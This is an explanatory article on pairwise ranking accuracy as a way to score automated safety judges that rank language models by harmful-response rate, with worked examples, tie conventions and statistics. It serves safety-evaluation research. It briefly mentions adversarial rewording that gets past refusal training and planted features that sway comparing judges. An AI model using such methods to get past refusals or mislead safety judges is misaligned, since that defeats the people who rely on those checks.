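# Pairwise ranking accuracy for comparing safety evaluators, and its relation to the true safety ordering of models

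## Judges, target models and the idea of a reference ordering

Pairwise ranking accuracy measures how well an automated judge ranks language models by safety. Developers, regulators and buyers often need to know which of several models is least likely to help with something dangerous. Nobody can read all the answers those models give, so testers commonly have another AI system, the judge, read them. They then rank the models under test, called target models, by how often the judge calls an answer harmful. Judges make mistakes, so a tester choosing between two of them needs a way to tell which is better. One way is to have each judge rank a group of target models whose order of safety is treated as known, called the reference ordering. A judge's pairwise ranking accuracy is the fraction of pairs it puts in the same order as the reference ordering. Most of the difficulty is in establishing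 that reference ordering.

### From a prompt to a ranking

Suppose a tester wants to compare four models, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. She sends each model the same 100 requests that a safe model should refuse, such as requests for directions for making a nerve agent or for a fabricated news story about a vaccine. A judge reads each response alongside its request and labels the response harmful or not harmful. It labels 4 of Ash's responses harmful, 9 of Birch's, 12 of Cedar's and 30 of Dogwood's. Each model's harmful-response rate is its count divided by 100, and sorting the rates from low to high gives the ranking Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood.

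Researchers call the same number the attack success rate when the requests are adversarial, meaning that someone has reworded or padded them to get past a model's training to refuse. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful output from a model) and found that 66 report this rate.

Real evaluations work the same way on a larger scale. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, has 12,000 confidential prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain that several language models jointly classify each response as violating or non-violating, and that the percentage of violating responses determines the tested model's grade, from Poor to Excellent.

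A judge includes both a model and the instructions it is given. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, and had one judge model assess them using twelve prompts that were worded differently but contained the same definition of harm. The harmful-response rate of one target model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording. DeepSeek V3 still ranked least safe under every wording, although models in the middle of the ranking changed places. A harmful-response rate therefore depends on both the judge and the target model, and a ranking can be more stable than the rates it is based on.

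Humans can also act as judges, but they seldom do so alone. In the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used purpose-trained classifiers, 35 used a general language model with a prompt, 14 searched responses for stock phrases of refusal, and 13 used human annotators, often alongside one of the automated methods. The obvious reason is volume, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) notes that some attacks try up to 10,000 variants of a single request, more than any annotation budget could cover. Ghosh and colleagues say that human reading typically gives the best labels but is hard to reproduce, which matters for a benchmark that has to apply the same standard to next year's models as to this year's. They use a small number of human ratings to check the automated judge.

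The work can also hurt the people who do it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research finding that repeated exposure to the worst material gave content moderators symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress, at levels comparable to those of emergency responders. Much less research exists on red-teamers.

### Scoring judges and comparing judges

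The judge in the example is a scoring judge, which looks at one response at a time. A scoring judge can give a graded verdict instead of a yes or no. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) have a judge rate each conversation's severity on a five-point scale, from 0 for the worst failure to 4 for a safe outcome, and average the ratings into a model score between 0 and 100.

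A comparing judge sees two responses to the same request side by side and picks one. The prompt in *Two to Tango* (2026) tells the judge to prefer the response that is "safer and still appropriately helpful", and to answer A, B or tie. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so careful testers show each pair in both orders. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, do this and record a tie whenever the two orders produce different winners.

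Comparing models in pairs takes more verdicts than scoring them separately. For four models and 100 requests, a scoring judge gives 400 verdicts, while a comparing judge that sees each pair in both orders gives 1,200. For twenty models, the numbers are 2,000 and 38,000. Testers can reduce the number of verdicts by comparing every model with one fixed model, or by comparing only some of the pairs.

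The usual way to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each target model a number, its strength, and assumes that the probability of one model beating another is the first model's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A model of strength 3 should therefore beat a model of strength 1 three times in four. Fitting Bradley-Terry means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable, using all the comparisons at once. Sorting the target models by strength then gives the ranking.

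It is unsettled whether judges that compare responses rank systems better than judges that score them individually. Anand estimated how reliably a single judge could separate systems given unlimited prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.986 for comparisons and 0.80 to 0.93 for scores from current judge models. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that scoring worked slightly better with strong judge models and comparing worked considerably better with weak ones. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features planted in a response sway comparing judges more easily than scoring judges. These studies all concern the general quality of answers, so their findings apply to safety only by analogy.

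A judge that compares two responses will pick a winner between two sets of working bomb instructions, and its verdict doesn't show that both were unacceptable. Such verdicts can be used to rank models, but not to calculate how often a model gives harmful responses.

### Two ways to check a judge

The usual check on a judge is verdict accuracy, which is how often its verdicts match human labels on a set of responses. The alternative is to ignore individual verdicts and look at the judge's ranking of the target models. The judge that does best on one check may not do best on the other, as the invented example shows once human labels and a second, stricter judge are added.

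| | Human labels | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash: harmful responses out of 100 | 6 | 4 | 26 |
| Birch | 15 | 9 | 35 |
| Cedar | 11 | 12 | 31 |
| Dogwood | 33 | 30 | 53 |
| Verdicts that match the human labels | | 95% | 80% |
| Pairs of models in the human order | | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The lenient judge gets only 20 of the 400 responses wrong, but seven of those errors are harmful responses from Birch that it marked as safe, which is enough to move Birch above Cedar in the ranking. The strict judge wrongly flags 80 safe responses as harmful, 20 from each model, so every model's rate goes up by the same amount and the order stays the same.

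Ghosh and colleagues deliberately built something like the strict judge. They tuned AILuminate's judge to rarely pass a violating response, and accepted many false alarms as a result. They expect the effect on grades to be limited because the systems that set the grading standard are subject to the same false alarms.

Verdict accuracy can also mislead when harm is rare. In Wan and colleagues' comparison on 1,040 responses to one kind of attack, the annotator labelled 48 responses harmful. The OpenAI Moderation classifier missed 35 of them and flagged 45 others. Its verdicts still matched the annotator's on 92% of responses because nearly all the responses were harmless. A judge that never flagged anything would have matched on 95%.

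The composition of the test set can also lower a judge's measured accuracy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges performed only slightly better than chance on human-labelled responses to adversarial attacks. A separate automated judge had already flagged every response in that set, so most of the easy refusals that raise judges' scores were missing. The set is a fair test of judges on hard cases, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they err over a whole benchmark.

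How well a judge ranks systems depends on which systems its errors affect. A judge biased toward one system will misplace that system even if it is nearly always right about the rest. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and tests it on 48 judges, using general answer quality rather than safety. It found that the judges most accurate on single responses were not always the best at ranking systems.

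Han and Kim measured how well five judges matched both individual human votes and the ordering of models that those votes produce. The judges evaluated 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Every judge agreed poorly with individual votes. The best reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.27 but still put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the voters' order. This is partly because individual votes are noisy, and the noise averages out over the about 120 battles for each pair.

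A judge's ranking of models has to be checked directly, not assumed to be accurate. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, ordered 21 of the 36 pairs correctly, little better than chance. The typical judge ordered 30 correctly. Han and Kim's preregistered prediction that rankings would hold up well across judges failed.

### Three orderings

That check needs something to compare the ranking with, and here it is easy to run together three different orderings of the same models.

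The judge's ordering is the ranking of models that the evaluation pipeline produces. Changing the judge may change that ranking, even if every response stays the same. Wan and colleagues compared two judges on identical responses. Llama-2 appeared more vulnerable than Llama-3 under the HarmBench classifier (attack success rates of 4.4% and 1.9%) but less vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation (3.5% and 7.7%). Their annotator saw no real difference between the two models.

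The reference ordering is the ranking that a tester treats as correct when scoring a judge. In the example it comes from the human labels, but it can also come from users' votes or another judge, and it may itself be flawed. Wan and colleagues offer their labels, which come from one annotator following one written guideline, as "one explicit reference point".

The true safety ordering ranks models by the property the tester cares about, if such a ranking exists. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why testers cannot observe it directly. The paper distinguishes the judge, J, from an ideal success criterion, s, which would classify every response correctly. If a company's policy defines harm, s is what an expert applying that policy would decide in each case. Testers normally have only J and a finite list of prompts that stands in for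 all the harmful requests they care about. An attack success rate is therefore an estimate of the unobserved probability that a response to a request from that wider population would count as harmful under s. A claim that one model is safer than another is a claim about these probabilities.

A reference ordering made carefully by qualified people can still rank something other than safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 choices by clinicians between pairs of medical answers and fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to them. The clinicians preferred GPT-OSS-120B most, but failed it on harmlessness in 18.0% of their ratings. They failed Llama 3.3 70B, second from the bottom in preference, in 6.8%. The models did not all face the same questions, so these percentages are not a safety ranking either. A judge that predicted the clinicians' choices perfectly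 would put GPT-OSS-120B first and have perfect pairwise ranking accuracy against their preference ordering.

A tester can observe only two of these orderings, the judge's and the reference. In the example, the strict judge agrees with the human labels on all six pairs. But if the judge and the labellers both overlook wrong drug doses given in a calm and helpful tone, and Ash produces many of these while Cedar produces almost none, Cedar may well be the safer model even though both orderings rank Ash above it. The same score of six out of six would be much stronger evidence about the true safety ordering if the labellers had been pharmacists.

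## How pairwise ranking accuracy is calculated

To calculate pairwise ranking accuracy, a tester checks, for each pair of target models, whether the judge's ranking and the reference ordering put the same model ahead.

### The formula and Kendall's tau

A group of n models contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four models make 6 pairs, six make 15 and twenty make 190. For each pair, the tester subtracts one model's harmful-response rate from the other's, once with the judge's rates and once with the reference rates. If the two differences have the same sign, the judge and the reference agree about which model is safer, and statisticians call the pair concordant. If the signs are opposite, the pair is discordant. With C concordant pairs,

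accuracy = C / [n(n − 1)/2]

The lenient judge in the invented example, with one wrong pair out of six, has an accuracy of 5/6, or 83%.

Many studies report Kendall's tau instead, a statistic from 1938 that uses the same counts. It subtracts the number of discordant pairs, D, before dividing:

tau = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

If no two models tie, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so D is the total number of pairs minus C. Substituting that into the formula gives tau = 2 × accuracy − 1, and therefore

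accuracy = (tau + 1)/2

The lenient judge's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A judge that orders models at random averages an accuracy of 0.5 and a tau of 0, and one that completely reverses the reference order has an accuracy of 0 and a tau of −1. The two scales are easy to confuse, but a tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs match the reference order, while an accuracy of 0.8 corresponds to a tau of 0.6.

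Both statistics weight every pair equally, however large the difference in safety. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking gets one pair wrong. Moving one model from one end of the ranking to the other gets n − 1 pairs wrong, a fraction 2/n of the total. A judge could rank twenty models perfectly except for placing the most dangerous one first, and still have 90% accuracy. Another judge could have the same accuracy by swapping nearby models throughout the list, with no model more than two ranks out of place. Most people would much prefer the second judge. Gera and colleagues point out that judges with the same tau need not produce the same ranking, since each can disagree with the reference about different systems.

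### Origins in machine translation

The criterion comes from machine translation, where researchers also needed to choose an automatic scorer, which they call a metric, to stand in for people. The best-known metric is BLEU, which counts the short sequences of words that a translation shares with one written by a human. For years researchers checked a metric by correlating its scores for a group of translation systems with human scores for the same systems. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed that these correlations are very sensitive to outliers, so one unusual system can make a metric look far more reliable than it is. They proposed comparing systems in pairs instead and counting how often a metric shows a difference that humans do not find or misses one that they do.

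In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) calculated each automatic metric's accuracy as the share of translation-system pairs it ranked in the same order as human annotators did. The title refers to deciding whether a new system is good enough to replace the current one. They used 2.3 million human ratings of sentences translated by 4,380 systems. They paired systems only within the same evaluation campaign, where annotators had rated the same sentences under the same conditions, which gave 3,344 pairs. COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings, agreed with the annotators on 83.4% of the pairs, and BLEU agreed on 74.6%.

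Kocmi and colleagues used only the signs of the differences because some metrics gave scores in different ranges for different languages. A gap of a given size therefore did not always mean the same thing, and correlations over the pooled gaps would have been misleading. The same problem arises with safety judges, because a strict judge reports higher harmful-response rates than a lenient one. Comparing signs allows both judges to be scored against one reference.

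The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) adopted pairwise ranking accuracy in 2021 for its competition between metrics. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) explain in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* that the measure was easy to interpret and matched how people use metrics, but that three language pairs provided too few pairs of systems to tell the metrics apart. Eight metrics had tied for first place. From 2022, the organisers gave the measure a quarter of the weight in the overall result and used other statistics for the rest.

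One of the 2023 entrants, GEMBA-MQM, already used a language model as a judge, with a prompt that has GPT-4 mark the errors in a translation. It had the highest pairwise accuracy of any entrant, 0.944, which is 235 of 249 pairs (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023, *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*). BLEU ordered 203 pairs correctly, and a baseline that used only the systems' names ordered 144. Since 2024 the competition has used soft pairwise accuracy, a variant that also accounts for how certain each comparison is (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*). By 2025 language models led the ranking for telling better systems from worse ones, but did less well at scoring single translations (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

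Gera and colleagues applied the same approach to judges of language models. Their 48 judges scored the answers of 63 systems to 500 instructions, and the reference ordering came from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. The best judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rating each answer on a five-step scale from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". It reached a tau of 0.83. If there were no ties, that equals an accuracy of 91.5%, or about 1,787 of 1,953 pairs ranked in the same order as the reference.

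The calculation does not require a judge. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use it in *DataDecide*, under the name "decision accuracy", to study the choice of training data. They trained small and large models on 25 different collections of text and checked whether the collections ranked in the same order at both sizes. The ranking from models with 150 million parameters matched the ranking at one billion parameters for about 80% of pairs, which is a tau of about 0.6. Although anyone could compute the benchmark scores behind the reference ordering, the scores varied between training runs on the same data, with a standard deviation as high as two percentage points for some collections. Magnusson and colleagues therefore averaged three runs of each large model before deciding which collection in each pair was better.

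### A worked example with real judges

Zhang's twelve-prompt study gives enough detail to do the calculation by hand for a safety benchmark. Zhang varied the prompts in two ways. "Atomic" prompts tell the judge to break a response into separate claims and assess each one, while "holistic" prompts ask for one overall assessment. "Identity" prompts give the judge a persona, such as a senior AI safety evaluator, while "neutral" prompts only describe the task. Each of the four combinations has three wordings, v1 to v3. All twelve prompts define a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in question.

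Each target model answered each request once, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4-6, gave about 28,800 verdicts in all. Zhang discarded the 4.6% in an unreadable format. Claude Sonnet 4-6 was also one of the six target models, so it judged some of its own answers.

Zhang collected no human labels, so the study gives no reason to treat any one ordering as the correct one. The table uses the prompt "atomic, identity, v2" as the reference for illustration, but any of the other eleven prompts would have worked as well. The figures are harmful-response rates in per cent.

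| Target model | Atomic, identity, v2 (reference) | Atomic, neutral, v2 | Holistic, neutral, v3 | Atomic, identity, v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 17.5 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 21.8 | 5.8 |
| GLM-5 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 23.0 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 37.5 | 15.3 |
| Pairs in the reference order | | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15, and one tie |

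"Atomic, neutral, v2" rates Kimi as slightly less safe than Sonnet, while the reference ranks Kimi as safer. It orders the other 14 pairs the same way as the reference, so its pairwise ranking accuracy is 14/15, or 93%.

A perfect score means only that a prompt ranks the models in the same order as the reference prompt. The prompt "Holistic, neutral, v3" scores 15/15, but its rates differ greatly from the reference rates. DeepSeek's rises from 13.3% to 37.5% and Sonnet's from 4.8% to 21.8%. If a buyer rejected any model with a rate above 20%, all six models would pass under the reference prompt, but three would fail under the v3 prompt.

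Outside safety, too, judges can rank pairs about equally well but differ in how accurate their ratings are. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines judges used to measure AI performance on occupational tasks. Two of them had almost identical pair accuracies, 0.595 and 0.596, but their average rating errors differed by 4.4 points.

"Atomic, identity, v1" gives GPT-4.1 and Kimi the same rate, 3.9%, and the accuracy formula does not yet cover ties. The-evaluator ranks the other 14 pairs in the same order as the reference, so its score could be 14/15, 14.5/15 or 14/14, depending on whether the tester counts the tie as an error, gives it half credit or excludes it.

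### Four ways to treat ties

Ties between whole systems are rare in translation, where metric scores usually have many decimal places. They are more common in safety testing, because good models produce few harmful responses and two models can easily have the same count. Three of Zhang's twelve prompts produce a tie in the published rates. Some of these ties may come from rounding, because Zhang reports rates to one decimal place.

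*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes the conventions researchers have used for handling ties. When the judge ties a pair, testers can drop the pair, give it half credit, or count it as an error. All three conventions leave out pairs that the reference ties. Deutsch and colleagues propose a fourth, which keeps every pair and gives the judge credit for a tie if the reference also ties that pair.

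In the next table, J is the number of pairs that only the judge ties, and B is the number that both the judge and the reference tie. The last column shows "atomic, neutral, v2" with its rates rounded to the nearest ten points. Rounding would give GLM-5, Kimi and Sonnet a rate of 10%, and GPT-4.1 and MiniMax a rate of 0%. That makes four tied pairs, and the other 11 pairs all agree with the reference.

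| Treatment of ties | Accuracy | Atomic, identity, v1 | Atomic, neutral, v2, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | C / (C + D) | 14/14 = 100% | 11/11 = 100% |
| Half credit | (C + J/2) / (C + D + J) | 14.5/15 = 97% | 13/15 = 87% |
| Error | C / (C + D + J) | 14/15 = 93% | 11/15 = 73% |
| Credit for predicted ties | (C + B) / all pairs | 14/15 = 93% | 11/15 = 73% |

When ties are dropped, a judge can score higher by tying pairs it would otherwise rank wrongly. Before rounding, "atomic, neutral, v2" had one pair wrong and scored 93%. Rounding discards information, but it turns that pair into a tie and raises the score to 100%. Deutsch and colleagues found a similar problem in the translation competition. The organisers left a sentence out of a metric's average if the metric gave all its translations the same score, so a metric could improve its result by producing ties on difficult sentences.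 The metric MaTESe appeared to beat Metric-X largely because its average covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X was ahead.

Counting ties as errors has the opposite fault, since a judge can improve its score by guessing. If it breaks each tie at random, it will get about half of those pairs right instead of none. Deutsch and colleagues found that random tie-breaking would raise MaTESe's tau under this convention from −0.46 to about 0.15, without making the metric any better at assessing translations.

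Half credit removes both incentives, because a tie in the judge's ranking earns the same credit as a coin toss would on average. If the reference ordering has no ties, half credit also keeps accuracy equal to (tau + 1)/2. It is therefore the most sensible default for such orderings.

Half credit is less satisfactory when ties in the reference are meaningful. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six items, which humans score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the last two items. Another gives the six items different scores, from 0 to 5, ranking four items that the humans considered equal. Under the first three conventions, the second metric gets 9 of 9 pairs right and the first gets 8 of 9. When correctly predicted ties also earn credit, the first metric gets 14 of 15 and the second only 9 of 15.

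The same reversal can happen in Zhang's data without any change in the prompts' verdicts. GPT-4.1 and Kimi are 0.7 points apart in the reference column, a difference of about three responses out of 400, which a cautious tester might call a tie. With credit for predicted ties, "atomic, identity, v1" would then rise from 14/15 to 15/15, and "holistic, neutral, v3" would fall from 15/15 to 14/15 because it separates two models that count as tied in the reference.

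Giving credit for predicted ties disadvantages judges whose scores are almost never exactly equal. Deutsch and colleagues therefore set a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie. Their procedure tries every difference between the judge's scores and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. WMT has used it for scoring single translations since 2023. Because the procedure chooses the threshold using the reference, the result is the highest accuracy the judge can reach on that particular data with any threshold.

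Applying the sign formula literally sets a convention for ties, even if the tester didn't intend one. The sign of zero is zero, so a tie in only one of the rankings counts as a disagreement and a tie in both counts as an agreement. This is the same as giving credit for predicted ties.

Testers also differ in which pairs they include. Kocmi and colleagues worried that a metric could get credit by luck for ranking practically equal systems, so they also calculated accuracy on only the 1,717 pairs that differed significantly in the human ratings. COMET's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 96.5%, and BLEU's from 74.6% to 88.2%. BLEU scores higher on this easier set than COMET does on the full set, although COMET is the better metric on both. Gao and colleagues similarly leave out pairs of systems whose confidence intervals overlap in the human ratings. An accuracy figure means little unless the tester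 states which pairs it covers and how ties were treated.

### How far the twelve prompts agree

Of the other eleven prompts, five give the same order as the arbitrary reference on all 15 pairs, three reverse one pair, and three have one tie. With half credit for ties, their average accuracy is 97%.

However, which prompt scores highest depends on the reference, even with the same judges and responses. If "holistic, identity, v1" were the reference, "holistic, neutral, v3" would drop from 15/15 to 14/15, because the new reference ranks Sonnet as less safe than GLM-5. "Holistic, identity, v2" would rise from 14/15 to 15/15, and "atomic, neutral, v2" would fall to 13/15.

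Zhang calculated tau for all 66 pairs of prompts instead of comparing each prompt with a reference. The mean was 0.89 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96), which converts to an accuracy of about 94%. The rates varied much more than the rankings. On average, a target model's highest rate across the twelve prompts was 13.4 percentage points above its lowest. Most of this came from wording alone, since the average gap was still 10.8 points when Zhang compared only prompts with the same structure and framing.

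In a second analysis, Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models, Claude Sonnet 4-6, MiniMax M2 and GLM-5. The mean tau fell to 0.74, which is an accuracy of 87%, or about two of 15 pairs out of order. Changing the judge model seems to disturb the order more than rewording the prompt does, but the comparison is confounded. For instance, GLM-5 judged all the v3 prompts and no others, so its effect can't be separated from that of the v3 wordings, which had already produced higher rates when Sonnet was the only judge.

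Zhang also measured how easily the order of each pair of models reverses with Sonnet as the only judge. Zhang used the bootstrap, which draws 400 requests at random from the original 400, with repeats allowed, and recalculates everything. Zhang did this 1,000 times and recorded how often at least two of the twelve prompts gave opposite orders for a pair. The table lists these reversal rates beside the number of prompts that depart from the majority order in the published rates.

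| Pair of target models | Reversal rate | Prompts that depart from the majority order |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 83.6% | 2 reversed, 1 tied |
| Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 67.9% | 1 reversed |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 55.8% | 1 tied |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 51.5% | 1 tied |
| Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2 | 16.5% | none |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 11.7% | none |
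| GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | none |
| The other eight pairs | 1.0% or less | none |

Zhang writes that both ends of the ranking are stable, with DeepSeek least safe and MiniMax safest under every prompt. The reversal rates support this for DeepSeek but not for MiniMax, which swaps order with GPT-4.1 in about half of the resamples.

Reversal rates this high are compatible with a mean tau of 0.89 because a reversal is counted even if only one of the twelve prompts gives a different order. For GPT-4.1 and MiniMax, eleven prompts give the same order and one has a tie at 4.2%. Each new draw of requests is likely to break that tie, and about half the time the result will contradict the other eleven prompts. A single tied prompt would therefore produce roughly the 51.5% reversal rate, which does not mean that two prompts chosen at random would give different orders half the time.

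Much of the disagreement concerns copyright. The rate for the 100 HarmBench copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points across the prompts, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4. Zhang suggests that responses such as paraphrases of protected text are open to interpretation. A tester who cares mainly about weapons or cybercrime could reasonably leave out the copyright requests, which might change the order in the middle of the ranking.

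Zhang concludes that such benchmarks are under-specified but does not call them inaccurate, because one wording may match the intended standard better than the others. Identifying that wording would require human labels. GLM-5 ranks as less safe than Sonnet under nine of the twelve prompts, safer under two, and tied under one. This majority is weak evidence about which model is really safer, because Sonnet gave all twelve verdicts.

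## How sample size and the gap between models affect the score

The 15 pairs behind a score of 14/15 are not independent. A judge that ranks Ash as safer than Birch, and Birch as safer than Cedar, must also rank Ash as safer than Cedar. Fifteen independent yes-or-no answers could come out in 32,768 combinations, whereas six models have only 720 possible orders. A high score is therefore easier to get by luck than it would be if the pairs were independent.

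### What a guessing judge scores

Suppose a judge picks one of the 720 orders at random, and neither ranking has ties. One order matches the reference on every pair. Five orders get exactly one pair wrong, because there are five pairs of neighbours to swap, and 14 orders get two pairs wrong. The judge therefore scores 15/15 with probability 1/720 (0.14%), at least 14/15 with probability 6/720 (0.83%) and at least 13/15 with probability 20/720 (2.8%). If the 15 pairs were independent coin tosses, the chance of getting 13 or more correct would be only 0.37%.

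Similar counting gives the spread of a guesser's scores for any number of models. Take the models from safest to least safe in the reference ordering, and insert each one at a random place in the judge's ranking. The k-th model belongs at the end of the list so far, and each place it lands short of the end makes one more pair wrong. It therefore adds anything from 0 to k − 1 wrong pairs, all equally likely, and the variance of that number is (k² − 1)/12. The insertions are independent, so their variances add up. Converting the total from wrong pairs to Kendall's tau gives, for n models,

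variance of tau = 2(2n + 5) / [9n(n − 1)]

Accuracy is (tau + 1)/2, so its standard deviation is half that of tau.

| Models | Pairs | Standard deviation of a guesser's tau | Standard deviation of a guesser's accuracy | Coin tosses with the same spread | Lowest score that a guesser reaches less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 0.35 | 18 points | 8 | 13/15 (87%) |
| 9 | 36 | 0.27 | 13 points | 14 | 27/36 (75%) |
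| 20 | 190 | 0.16 | 8 points | 38 | 121/190 (64%) |

Twenty models make 190 pairs, but giving 190 as the sample size greatly overstates the evidence. If an evaluator ranks the models at random, its pairwise accuracy varies as much as the share of heads in 38 coin tosses. The equivalent number of tosses grows roughly in proportion to the number of models, while the number of pairs grows with its square.

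A random ranking of Han and Kim's nine models would get at least 21 pairs right, as GPT-6 Luna did, 31% of the time. It would get at least 30 right, as the typical judge did, only 0.6% of the time.

Doing better than random guessing is a weak standard, though. Judges that score 13/15 and 15/15 both meet it, and the two pairs that the first judge ranked wrongly may involve models that are almost equally safe. A high score is also more likely to be due to luck when a tester tries many judges and keeps the one that scores highest.

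### Where the random error comes from

If another tester repeated the whole evaluation, the judge's score might change because the prompts were different, the target models answered differently, the judge gave different verdicts on the same answers, or the tester chose other models. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Using more prompts reduces the error from sampling prompts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) states that the variance of the estimated difference between two systems is the variance of the difference on a single input, divided by the number of inputs. The same holds when the scores come from an automatic metric, but adding inputs does not change the metric's bias.

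Quadrupling the number of prompts therefore halves the random error, and how much that matters depends on the gap between the models' true rates. Suppose two models have true harmful-response rates of 10% and 12%, and their responses are independent. A sample of 100 prompts will put them in the wrong order about 33% of the time, 400 prompts about 18% of the time, and 1,600 prompts about 4% of the time. If the true rates are 10% and 20%, 100 prompts will put them in the wrong order only about 2% of the time.

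Giving both models the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise. A prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and this shared variation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that separate prompts could in theory do better for some data, but shared prompts were generally more efficient on the translation data they tested.

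When human labellers and the judge read the same responses, an unrepresentative set of prompts shifts both rankings in the same direction, so the judge can score 15/15 even though both rankings get the models' true order wrong. When the reference comes from different prompts, as with user votes on Chatbot Arena, the two rankings have separate sampling errors, which lower even a perfect judge's score.

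Responses are a source of error because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same request may get a refusal on one try and full instructions on the next. With n prompts and k responses to each, the variance of a model's harmful-response rate is

B/n + W/(nk)

Here B measures how much the chance of a harmful response differs between prompts, and W measures how much the outcome varies when the same prompt is repeated. Extra responses to the same prompt shrink only the second term. For example, two models might each give harmful responses 10% of the time. The first has a 10% chance of giving a harmful response to each prompt, so repeating a prompt is as informative as using a new one. The second always gives harmful responses to a tenth of the prompts and never to the others, so repeating a prompt adds no information. Zhang's reversal rates account only for the choice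 of requests, because each model answered each request once.

Repeating the judge's verdicts removes only the judge's own randomness, which may be a small part of the problem. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) had an automatic judge score 651 translations ten times each. The standard deviation of a translation's scores averaged 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.6 points among ten professional annotators who each scored every translation once. Yet the judge agreed with an expert-revised standard on only 60% of pairs of translations, while the annotators averaged 55%. Averaging more runs would hardly have raised the judge's agreement, because its scores already varied so little.

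Human labels are usually scarce, and Gao, Sicilia and Shi describe a method that needs fewer of them, called prediction-powered evaluation. The judge scores all the responses, and people label a small random subset. On that subset, the tester measures how far the judge's difference between two models is from the human difference, then uses that gap to correct the judge's estimate on the rest. The corrected estimate is unbiased even when the judge is biased. The fraction of labels saved is about the square of the correlation, across prompts, between the judge's differences and the human ones. A correlation of 0.6 would save about 36% of the labels, provided that the unlabelled set is much larger than the labelled one.

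### Soft pairwise accuracy

In the invented example from the start, humans labeled 15 of Birch's 100 responses and 11 of Cedar's as harmful. This difference is weak evidence that Cedar is safer, but plain accuracy is computed as if the order were certain.

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) proposed soft pairwise accuracy to deal with this. This measure scores each pair by the agreement between two significance levels instead of marking it right or wrong. The calculation for a pair of models, i and j, is as follows.

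1. Take the human labels and, for each prompt separately, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two models' labels. The result imitates a world in which the models are equally safe.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times, and record the share of reshuffles in which model i beats model j by at least as much as it did in the real data. This share is a p-value. A value near 0 is strong evidence that i is safer, a value near 1 is strong evidence that j is safer, and a value near 0.5 means that the labels cannot separate them.
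3. Do the same with the judge's verdicts to get a second p-value.
4. Subtract the absolute difference between the two p-values from 1. This is the judge's credit for the pair.

Soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs:

SPA = [2 / n(n − 1)] × Σ (1 − |p(human) − p(judge)|)

Rounding every p-value to 0 or 1 before subtracting would turn this back into plain accuracy.

The table applies the formula to two pairs from the invented example. The reshuffling depends on how many requests drew a harmful response from both models in a pair, which is assumed to be zero here.

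| | Human p | Lenient judge's p | Credit | Strict judge's p | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar safer than Birch | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
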